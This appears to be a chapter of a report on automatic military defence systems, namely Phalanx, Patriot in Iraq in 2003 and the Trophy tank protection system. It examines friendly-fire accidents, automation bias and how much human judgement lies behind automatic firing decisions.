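### Phalanx and the last two miles

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with its own radars. It can exchange data with Aegis but can also operate without it. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute and holds 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds of firing. The Navy developed weapons of this kind after Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967.

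The website NavWeaps gives the distance at which each step happens. The times below follow from those distances and the two missile speeds used earlier.

| Step | Distance from the ship, in nautical miles | Seconds to impact at 600 knots | Seconds to impact at 2.5 times the speed of sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search radar finds the missile and the computer starts a track | 10 | 60 | 22 |
| A second radar locks on | 5 | 30 | 11 |
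| The gun opens fire | About 2 | 12 | 4 |
| The missile comes within the effective range of an older type of round | 0.8 | 5 | 2 |

While tracking the contact, the computer applies three tests. The contact must be coming closer, it must be able to hit the ship from its present course and speed, and its speed must fall between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can change. Phalanx does not recognise IFF replies, so a working transponder would not protect a friendly jet that met the three tests.

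While the gun fires, its radar tracks both the target and the stream of bullets, and the computer corrects the aim to bring them together. The computer counts a target as destroyed if it disappears from the radar, or if it breaks up and abruptly changes speed and direction. The gun then moves on to the next target or stops. The computer can handle up to six threats at a time.

The crew must load the Phalanx gun, turn it on and put it in automatic mode before it can fire on its own. They control it from a panel in the combat information centre. An operator watching a 600-knot contact has about 18 seconds between the radar's lock-on and the first shots, and less than seven for the faster missile. The gun can react much faster when a contact appears at close range. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that a crew could set it to fire two seconds after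 detection.

*Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the Navy, describes guns like Phalanx as built for responses "that exceed human reaction times". This is a good reason to have an automatic mode, but it also means that an operator may be unable to stop a mistake. The captain therefore controls Phalanx mainly by choosing when to put it in automatic mode. The Stark's Phalanx was on standby, so it posed no danger to friendly aircraft nearby but did not defend the ship.

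### The burst that hit USS Missouri

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces. The Missouri launched chaff, and the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, fired a short burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the battleship. One went through a thin bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* says the Jarrett's gun fired the burst during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi missile. It says the gun was in automatic mode and "malfunctioned", without identifying a fault. Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, describes the missile attack and the burst as separate events. The Gloucester shot down the missile before dawn, when the Jarrett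 was too far away to use its gun. That afternoon, after the Gloucester had left, the crew of another British ship saw smoke from an onshore oil well and warned that a missile was probably coming. The Missouri launched chaff that fell between it and the Jarrett, and the Jarrett's gun then fired.

Parken's account gives more detail about the timing, while the Pentagon's comes from a report on exposure to depleted uranium, in which the incident was a side issue. If Parken is right, people made the first mistake by reporting a missile that did not exist. But that mistake does not explain why the gun fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips. Chaff drifts on the wind, so it should have failed the minimum-speed test unless the operator had set the limit very low. A fault in the radar or the software is therefore likely.

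The Jarrett's crew had left the gun in automatic mode with a friendly ship in range. This was reasonable if they expected a missile, and the Missouri's crew had also put their four guns in automatic mode that morning, though none of them fired. Nobody on the Jarrett chose to shoot at the chaff, and the computer's criteria for firing did not include what lay behind the target.

### The bomber shot down by the Yugiri

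The second accident began with a person's order. In June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E bomber that was towing a target for the crew to practise on. Both men on the bomber ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri rescued them.

Officials first suspected that the gun was at fault. According to The Virginian-Pilot, Japanese defence officials said that its program was supposed to prevent it from shooting down the bomber. The newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (October 1996) later reported that the Japanese investigation blamed the crew. The gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the bomber to confirm its position, and the captain had failed to catch the mistake. NavWeaps adds that the gun was under manual control and that the bomber was still within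 the gun's range when the officer gave the order.

The gun's radar locked on to the aircraft instead of the target behind it. The two were flying at the same height, speed and course, and Phalanx could not use IFF to tell them apart, so the crew had to keep the gun from firing until the bomber had passed. According to *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021), American officials said the target was 2.5 miles behind the bomber, which at 340 knots would have given the crew about 25 seconds between the two. A Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long, which would have left about half a second, too little for any gunnery officer to time the order safely. The American figure is more plausible because nobody sensible would plan a live shoot with the shorter cable.

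Requiring a person's order to fire did not prevent the accident on the Yugiri. The Navy has since added cameras to Phalanx that can help an operator see what the gun is pointing at. The cameras might have saved the bomber if the gunnery officer had looked at the picture before giving the order.

### USS Gravely's close call

On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile that the Houthi movement in Yemen had fired into the Red Sea. The missile came within a nautical mile of the ship, a senior defence official confirmed in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). American destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*.

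One type of Houthi cruise missile flies at about 1,100 kilometres an hour, according to Tollast's *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (2024). At that speed, it covers eight nautical miles in 48 seconds and one nautical mile in six. The Maritime Executive reported in *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) that US Central Command confirmed the interception but did not specify whether the Gravely was the target. With the missile a mile away, the crew had little time to establish whether it was aimed at their ship.

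The official would not explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Military Times that the missile may have flown so low that the crew detected it late. The crew may also have fired other weapons and missed. The official also did not say whether the gun was in automatic mode. The Gravely's escape is therefore good evidence that a ship needs a weapon that can fire within seconds, but weaker evidence that a computer has to decide when to use it.

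### Whose decision is it?

Galluch told Scharre that the aim is always to have "a conscious decision to fire a weapon". On this view, a captain who activates an Auto-Special rule has already decided to shoot at low, fast, incoming contacts from the north-west, and the computer carries out the order. The crew keeps watch, and the captain can still withdraw the order.

Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, describes the division of labour differently in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). A person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target itself after a person activates it. He classes Aegis, in its automatic mode, as an autonomous weapon that people supervise. His definition supports the view that the machine chooses the target and the choice is the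 captain's in name only, although Work is not criticising Aegis. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, also lists Aegis and Phalanx among weapons that can select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger each time.

The destroyer's three contacts show why both descriptions can seem right. The captain did, in effect, decide to shoot at the sea-skimming missile, since it was exactly the kind of object the rule was for. The captain never decided to shoot at a friendly jet, but at most accepted some risk that the computer would fire on one by mistake, which it then did. The captain remains responsible for both shots, but only the shot at the missile carried out the captain's judgement about the target.

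The American standing rules raise the same difficulty, because they require forces to assess all the known facts before treating a threat as imminent. A few measurements may be enough to recognise a missile in flight, but a rule about height and speed leaves out much of the evidence about hostile intent, such as whether a pilot is lost or has answered on another radio frequency. Deciding in advance to fire is therefore much easier to justify for missiles than for aircraft with people on board. Aegis lets captains make this distinction by choosing Auto-Special for cruise missiles and Auto SM, which still requires a person's approval, for aircraft.

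How long the rule stays active, and over what area, also matters. Work cites CAPTOR, an American mine that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Nobody approved its individual shots, but the risk was very low because it ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, a small flying weapon designed to hunt for missile launchers, because leaders feared that mistakes would become more likely as it searched a wider area or flew for longer. By that reasoning, a captain who activates Auto-Special for ten minutes over an empty sea has made a fairly specific decision, unlike one who leaves it on for a week beside an air corridor.

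Phalanx fits the first view less well in one respect. An Aegis captain approves rules written by the ship's own crew, which Scharre contrasts with the Patriot crews of 2003, who relied on rules that others had written years before. By that standard Phalanx looks more like Patriot, because its designers wrote the tests and the crew can mainly adjust the speed limits and switch the gun on or off. But very few harmless things fly straight at a warship at high speed within two miles. The Pentagon's directive does not require its special senior review for supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks (Scharre 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*).

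### What the captain has to know

An automatic shot reflects the captain's judgement only if the captain could roughly predict it. To do so, the captain must know what is currently flying nearby, including friendly aircraft whose transponders may have failed. A rule the captain approved months earlier in port cannot include this information, so the captain has to check the airspace when activating the rule and keep checking afterwards.

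The captain also has to understand how the doctrine statements interact. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found that they did not trust the system enough to let it fire unaided, partly because they did not fully understand these interactions. Another reason was that rough weather and nearby coasts can make a radar show contacts that do not exist or miss real ones. The Aegis radar's error rate is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the operators were too cautious.

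Montgomery thinks the Navy relies too heavily on a human step before firing. She imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea whose firing key is off when supersonic missiles appear. The crew has less than five seconds between the alarm for battle stations and the impact, and the ship is lost. A warning that short is realistic when a crew detects missiles late, which is a strong reason to have automatic rules ready. The case for activating them on a peacetime patrol is weaker, because a single mistaken launch could start the fighting that the patrol is meant to prevent.

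Testing helps, but crews test their rules mostly in peacetime. Scharre warns that in war, crews will face unfamiliar combinations of aircraft, and enemies who try to deceive the system. Equipment and training can also be worse than the captain assumes. After the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in December 2024, a Navy investigation found a long pattern of failed equipment and rushed training, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

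Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the Pentagon to certify autonomous weapons before it awards contracts, so that the armed forces and Congress know under what conditions a system is most likely to fail. A captain needs the same information before activating an automatic mode. Certification could provide some of it, but not what a crew learns by testing its rules against the traffic in a particular sea.

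Recent changes on American ships have mostly concerned how systems share information. In September 2025 Kunstmann reported that Navy engineers were integrating Phalanx upgrades with Aegis so that the gun could coordinate with the ship's other defences. Phalanx cannot read IFF replies, and identifications from Aegis could make up for this if the gun used them to withhold fire, but Kunstmann does not report that it will. Lockheed Martin's *Integrated Combat System* advertises one common design for the surface fleet and faster delivery of new software. Neither source describes a new aid for deciding whether to fire or a change in who authorises it. Faster updates could fix known faults sooner, but whenever an update affected the automatic rules, the crew would have to retest those rules with the firing key off before the captain could rely on them.

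## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that travels on trucks. A battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control cabin with a small crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot interceptors destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. The crew that shot down the Tornado had authority to fire in self-defence, as a ship's captain does, and used it after their computer wrongly classified the aircraft as a missile.

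Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a crew in which a tactical control officer identifies each target and decides whether to engage it, and an assistant fires. How much the crew decides depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and other air-defence systems, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in automatic mode the computer fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort an interceptor in flight.

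Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. These missiles home in on radar signals, which a Patriot battery must transmit to search the sky.

### The loss of the Tornado

Early on 23 March, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot interceptor hit it and killed both crew members.

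The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. The Patriot computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. As the Tornado descended, its profile matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for one coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired.

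The ministry did not say who gave the order. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that a person approved the shot. Hawley links both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The British findings on the Tornado fit Scharre's version better, because the board believed the crew could have delayed firing.

Several safeguards should have protected the aircraft.

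| Safeguard | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not show |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| The computer's criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq might have |
| Information from headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
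| The aircraft's route | The planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| The crew's judgement | Their training had not focused on Iraqi weapons or on spotting false alarms |

The ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The airmen could not follow the procedure for returning without IFF because they did not know about the fault. The board thought the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, loading the codes would not have saved this aircraft.

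The crew communicated with battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The board thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Even without that picture, the crew might have avoided the mistake by waiting. The board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed the crew if the aircraft had been a real anti-radiation missile.

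The American investigators put more weight on the transponder. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the system had misidentified the aircraft because the transponder failed. It found no negligence by the crew, and nobody was disciplined. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules.

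The British board accepted this but criticised the rules themselves as "not robust enough" to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The criticism is the more useful finding because any transponder can fail, so a rule that lets a crew fire at a contact that doesn't reply needs another way to protect friendly aircraft. The board's published recommendations mostly concerned British equipment and coordination with the Americans. The head of RAF Strike Command added three of his own: an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, and a review of doctrine to improve airspace coordination and liaison at the air operations centre.

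### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery did so in preparation for firing. The Defense Science Board said the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. Central Command told AP that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but caused no American casualties.

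*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how flaws in military software contribute to accidents, reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to their aircraft. It also cites evidence that testers had found before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had not corrected the problem or included it in operators' training.

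### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that they had batteries put their launchers on standby so that the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from the Karbala area. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. A Patriot battery mistook Lieutenant Nathan White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, reported a missile heading for itself and the troops it was protecting. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two launches.

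Hawley gives a different account, in which the computer was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the supposed target, detected no missile there and locked on to White's aircraft.

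Hawley's account of the order is more convincing because it explains how a person could start an engagement without meaning to. It also explains why the computer reported a ballistic missile when the only real object nearby was a much slower jet, which Central Command's summary did not explain. His account of the interceptor's last turn is less certain. Scharre, who corresponded with Hawley, treats it as a possibility and says the Army's investigators never established why the interceptor hit the jet.

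The second battery's report may have done little to confirm the first. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. If that happened near Karbala, the two batteries agreed because the same fault affected both.

Under the standby rule, the computer could not launch a missile until a person acted. But the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, so he gave what was in effect an order to fire without having decided to shoot at anything.

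An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the evidence looked much clearer afterwards than it had at the time. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

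The Defense Science Board's task force judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The task force counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

The two friendly aircraft bring the total to 11 engagements, of which 18 per cent were mistakes. *Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent because it counts the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot battery did not fire, as a twelfth engagement.

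The task force also compared the number of missiles with the number of friendly flights. While about 60 Patriot units watched the sky, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. With so many friendly flights per missile, many of a computer's alarms can be false even if it classifies almost every flight correctly. As a hypothetical example, a computer that recognised every real missile but mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have raised nine true alarms and about four false ones over the whole war. If it had mistaken one flight in 1,000, about 41 of its 50 alarms would have been false.

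A crew that had watched the computer classify thousands of flights correctly could easily assume that its missile alarms were just as reliable. Trusting an alarm for an anti-radiation missile was even more dangerous if Iraq fired few or none of them, because nearly every such alarm would then be false.

The task force found three main weaknesses:

- Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had ever pushed through a proper fix.
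- Patriot, AWACS aircraft and Aegis ships did not share a reliable common picture of the airspace, which could leave a battery "very much alone".
- Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack better than the war they were fighting.

It recommended repairing Mode 4, giving returning aircraft safe corridors and improving the exchange of information between systems. It also recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more oversight and control of Patriot's main actions. These recommendations work best together, because an operator with more control over the launch but no better information would often still have to rely on the computer.

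### Why crews trusted the computer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly against other evidence. Army researchers whom Scharre quotes described Patriot operators as showing "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". An internal Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

Hawley traces that trust to decisions over two decades. Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is far more air traffic and identification is harder. Early studies in which Hawley took part suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the computer handled ambiguous cases poorly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using that mode.

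The Gulf War of 1991 changed the Army's view of the automatic mode. Iraqi ballistic missiles left operators too little time to manage each step of an engagement, and the automatic mode seemed to work. Armed Forces Journal's *Controlling armed robots* says the Army continued to treat it as safe against ballistic missiles and similar threats until the 2003 shootdowns, although tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks.

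Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 that described the known problems people have supervising automatic systems and how they applied to air defence. Over the following years the Army reduced the experience of its Patriot crews and the training it gave them. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory assigned Hawley to study the question.

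Hawley concluded that the Army had taught crews to carry out drills but not to question the computer's output. Operators need to know a system well to recognise when it is wrong, and they lose that familiarity when the computer performs most of the tasks. In his view, "an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" is in effect fully automatic. He is not a neutral witness, because the accidents vindicated his warning, but he gave it 11 years before they happened.

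*Machine Failing* puts less weight on training. It argues that even experienced operators could have done little, because the IFF problems left them without the time or information to overrule the computer. It mainly blames the way the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, developed Patriot, because they waited too long to find out whether operators could cope with the system's weaknesses.

The Tornado case supports both explanations. A crew shows automation bias when it neglects other evidence, and this crew had very little other evidence. But they might have waited if their training had taught them how often a contact's classification changes. The F/A-18 case is weaker evidence of bias, because the director was mistaken about what his own order would do.

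A controlled experiment could show how often a wrong label misleads a crew, which two accidents cannot. Two groups would assess the same radar tracks, but only one would see a computer's identifications, some of which would be wrong. If that group made more errors on the wrongly labelled tracks, the difference would measure the effect of the label.

Such an experiment, run with students or members of the public, could show that the tendency exists and whether a shorter time limit makes it worse, but the size of the effect would not carry over directly to Patriot crews. Trained operators know more reasons to doubt a label, but the crews of 2003 had also learned to trust the system, so they might have done better or worse than beginners. Volunteers would also know that no missile is coming, and an hour in a laboratory cannot reproduce weeks of uneventful watches.

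Hawley reported in 2017 that operational tests of new Patriot software with real crews still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. By then the Army was teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications, but it had not made the training much longer and still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

### The case for a fast response

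The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) says that Patriot "undoubtedly saved many lives". Nobody knows how many people the nine missiles would have killed, but all nine were heading for areas Patriot was defending. If every crew had waited for a higher headquarters to confirm each alarm, some of those missiles might have got through and killed more people than the three who died on the two aircraft.

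After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew all their authority to engage, even in self-defence. They could fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley objects that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to request permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

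Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. They are hard to reconcile with the American standing rules, under which a unit commander always keeps the right of self-defence. The Air Force seems to have decided that mistaken shots by these units were more dangerous than late ones.

Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot, and that operators who trust the computer too little can also cause a disaster. But the crews in Iraq had only nine engagements in 30 days, so commanders could have kept a fast procedure for ballistic missiles and required more evidence before a crew fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile. This might have saved the Tornado, at some extra risk to the battery, but it would not have saved White, because the computer reported a ballistic missile in his case.

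### When approval is a formality

For about 20 years before Hawley wrote, American air and missile defence systems had to be under "positive human control". He says nobody ever defined the term clearly, and that developers and commanders were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. A person approved the shot at the Tornado, but that approval alone is little evidence of who judged the target.

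A person needs evidence that the computer has not already used to make a real decision. Patriot used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for recognising a hostile missile. A crew who took the Tornado's failure to reply as confirmation were therefore counting the same evidence twice. A call from headquarters about aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem would have given them new information.

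The person deciding whether to fire also needs enough time to use the evidence, and training in what to look for. Commander Carlson of the USS Sides had only a few minutes to judge the Iranian airliner, but he knew its altitude and the F-14's limits. The Patriot crew had about one minute to judge a symbol on a screen, which they had been instructed to trust. The law allowed them to hold their fire, but they had almost no grounds for doing so.

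Commanders can judge most of this before a battery goes into action, because they know whether its data link works, whether it has the current IFF codes and how its crew has trained. If they let a crew with a poor data link fire in self-defence, they are relying mainly on the engineers who wrote the computer's criteria, even if a crew member presses the button.

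## Trophy: automatic defence on tanks

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to question the computer's label, but a tank crew has less than a second to react to a rocket-propelled grenade fired from across the street. Many armies are therefore buying active protection systems, which detect and respond to such weapons automatically. Feickert (2016), in *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*, a report for the US Congress, distinguishes "soft kill" systems, which confuse the incoming weapon, from "hard kill" systems, which physically destroy or deflect it.

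Trophy is a hard-kill system made by the Israeli company Rafael. Israel has used it since 2011 and fits it to all new Merkava Mark IV tanks and Namer troop carriers (Israel's Ministry of Defense, *Historic ceremony in Germany marks the launch of the first Leopard tank*). The US Army has bought it for Abrams tanks but normally keeps the kits for wartime instead of mounting them in daily service (Prus, 2026, *EuroTrophy presents Trophy active protection system configuration with drone defence features*).

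### From the radar to the launcher

A data sheet from Leonardo DRS (2023), Rafael's American partner, describes the sequence, and Lappin's *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats* describes the hardware.

1. Four radar antennas around the turret watch in every direction. When someone fires at the tank, the radar detects the projectile and the computer classifies it.
2. The computer tracks the projectile, calculates its path and alerts the crew.
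3. If the projectile is going to hit the vehicle, one of two rotating launchers turns towards it and fires a burst of metal into its path.
4. The computer traces the path back to the launch point and reports it to the crew.

Trophy does not fire at a projectile that is going to miss the tank. This saves ammunition and avoids needless explosions, but it also means Trophy will not stop a grenade aimed at soldiers walking beside the tank.

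### Why nobody can approve the shot

A common type of rocket-propelled grenade leaves the launcher at about 120 metres per second and accelerates to roughly 300. At an average of 250, it covers 100 metres in 0.4 seconds and 200 metres in 0.8 seconds. If Trophy has to hit it 10 metres from the tank, it has 0.36 seconds to do so when the grenade is fired from 100 metres away and 0.76 seconds when it is fired from 200.

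A person waiting for a light to come on takes about a quarter of a second to press a button. Choosing between two responses takes longer, and a driver surprised by a hazard often needs a second or more to brake. Suppose Trophy spent 0.2 seconds on detection and calculation, then turned on a light to request the crew's permission to fire. If the grenade came from 100 metres away, the crew would have 0.16 seconds to respond, which is too short even for a simple button press. If it came from 200 metres, they would have 0.56 seconds, and a gunner with a finger on the button might press it in time. But the gunner would only be reacting to the light, without looking at the grenade or at the people around the tank.

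Guided missiles can give the crew more time. At the same speed, a missile fired from three kilometres away takes 12 seconds to arrive, so a crew that detected the launch could in principle approve the interception. Their approval would add little, because the decision depends mainly on whether the missile will hit the tank, and radar can measure that better than a person.

### What the commander decides beforehand

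A commander who switches on Trophy approves every later interception in advance, much as a ship's captain does by putting Phalanx in automatic mode. The commander also chooses the tank's route, and so whether an interception is likely to happen in an open field or beside houses.

The infantry's position is harder to manage because soldiers often walk close to tanks to protect them or use them as cover. Leonardo DRS says that users can define protection zones to suit the situation. In 2022, the US Army tried out Iron Fist, a similar Israeli system, on its Bradley troop carriers. *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley*, by DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, records that senior sergeants in the trial asked for a way to put zones on standby while soldiers climb in and out. Standby protects the soldiers from their own vehicle's interceptor, but leaves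 part of the vehicle undefended while its passengers are most exposed.

Commanders need practice to make these choices well. In the Army's Trophy trials of 2018, a platoon of tanks manoeuvred against a mock enemy without any simulation of Trophy's effects. DOT&E found that this made it harder for the unit to develop tactics.

### Returning fire

Trophy made its first combat interception on 1 March 2011, on a Merkava patrolling the border with Gaza. Defense Update's *Merkava 4 Equipped with Trophy Defeats an RPG* (2011) reports that the system detected a grenade, alerted the crew and destroyed it. According to StrategyPage's *Armor* (2011), the crew realised what had happened only afterwards. The accounts are compatible, because a crew has no time to understand an alert that comes a fraction of a second before the explosion.

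Soldiers then identified a gunman in the area and killed him, according to the army statement quoted in Hartman's *Anti-tank missile defense system stops attack on IDF tank*. Shooting him was a human decision, separate from the interception of the grenade, and it needs its own justification, either as self-defence or as an attack on a lawful target.

Rafael says one of Trophy's main advantages is that it helps the crew return fire. One of its executives told Breaking Defense (2018) that a tank that only protects itself will remain a target, and that Trophy gives "the exact location of the shooter". Cranny-Evans (2026), in *Operation Roaring Lion*, calls the location approximate and adds that the Merkava's turret can turn towards it automatically if the crew wishes. The return fire may also come from a weapon more powerful than the tank's own gun. IAI, which makes the radar, describes a tank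 crew in Gaza who used the launch point to direct a helicopter against the attackers.

Even an exact launch point shows only where the grenade came from. The shooter may have left, and a family may be living in the next room. A crew whose gun already points at a window could easily treat the location the computer gives as proof of who is behind that window, as the Patriot crews trusted their computer's labels. The tank crew usually has at least a few seconds to look, because the interception has dealt with the immediate danger, although a second shooter may be about to fire.

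### Results in combat and in tests

During the 2006 war in Lebanon, before Israel had Trophy in service, attackers hit more than 40 Israeli tanks, mostly with anti-tank missiles. In the 2014 war in Gaza, reportedly no Merkava tank suffered significant damage, and Israeli officials gave Trophy much of the credit, according to TWZ's *Merkava Tank's Trophy Protection System Showcased In Hamas Video*. Trophy may have contributed to the difference, but the two wars also involved different enemies and terrain.

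The Israeli military estimates that Trophy intercepted thousands of missiles and grenades in the Gaza war that began in October 2023, with a success rate of 85 per cent (Greenberg 2026, *New Trophy deal expands defensive suite's Leopard 2 A8 tank user base*). If it intercepted 3,000, about 530 others got past it. The military is the system's main user, and outsiders cannot check how it counted failures.

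The worst known loss came on 31 October 2023, when an anti-tank missile hit a Namer and killed 11 soldiers. The Alma Center, an Israeli research group, called this the one exception to Trophy's success in the early ground fighting. Army Recognition's *Israel's Rafael upgrades its Trophy active protection system to counter kamikaze drones* says that attackers have also beaten Trophy by firing missiles in quick succession and grenades from extremely close range. Both methods work because the system needs time to react.

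The American tests provide evidence from outside Israel, though the maker had a lot of influence over the first series.

| Live-fire tests | Number | Conditions | DOT&E's public assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2017 | 46 | Mostly simple | Trophy countered two of the three classes of threat tested; results probably optimistic |
| Second series, finished by September 2019 | 62 | Some with rain, background clutter or concrete walls | Full results classified |
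| Fiscal year 2022 | 39 | Some with gunfire, nearby vehicles or a turning turret | Trophy intercepted most threats |

In 29 of the 2017 tests, the Army's programme manager changed or cancelled any shot that Rafael did not expect Trophy to stop, according to DOT&E. Breaking Defense reported the next year that American testers had fired at a Trophy-equipped tank 48 times "without a kill". If most of those shots came from the 2017 tests, the result is weak evidence of how well Trophy would protect a tank from attackers who choose their own angles.

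In 2023 DOT&E concluded that Trophy is effective "with exceptions for certain range conditions and engagement profiles". Its *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Packages (SEPs) and Active Protection System (APS)* does not specify the exceptions, which are covered in two classified reports. These exceptions matter to a commander deciding how far to rely on the system. DOT&E had earlier warned that an interception can also leave enough of the warhead to damage the vehicle or injure its crew, although it judged the Abrams's own armour adequate against the debris.

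### Drones that fly too slowly

Trophy's designers built it to stop fast projectiles arriving roughly from the side. A small drone flies slowly and can dive onto the roof, where a tank's armour is thin. In October 2024, Rafael showed reporters a video of an upgraded Trophy destroying a diving drone, without explaining how the upgrade worked, according to Defense News' *Trophy vehicle defense system gets top attack upgrade* (2024).

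In the spring of 2026 the Lebanese group Hezbollah began regularly attacking Israeli tanks with drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Some are controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, so the defenders cannot jam them. Cranny-Evans explains that the radar on an older Trophy filters out slow objects and might not detect such a drone. Altman (2026), in *Hezbollah Ramping Up FPV Drone Attacks On IDF In Lebanon*, could not establish whether the tanks there had the upgrade.

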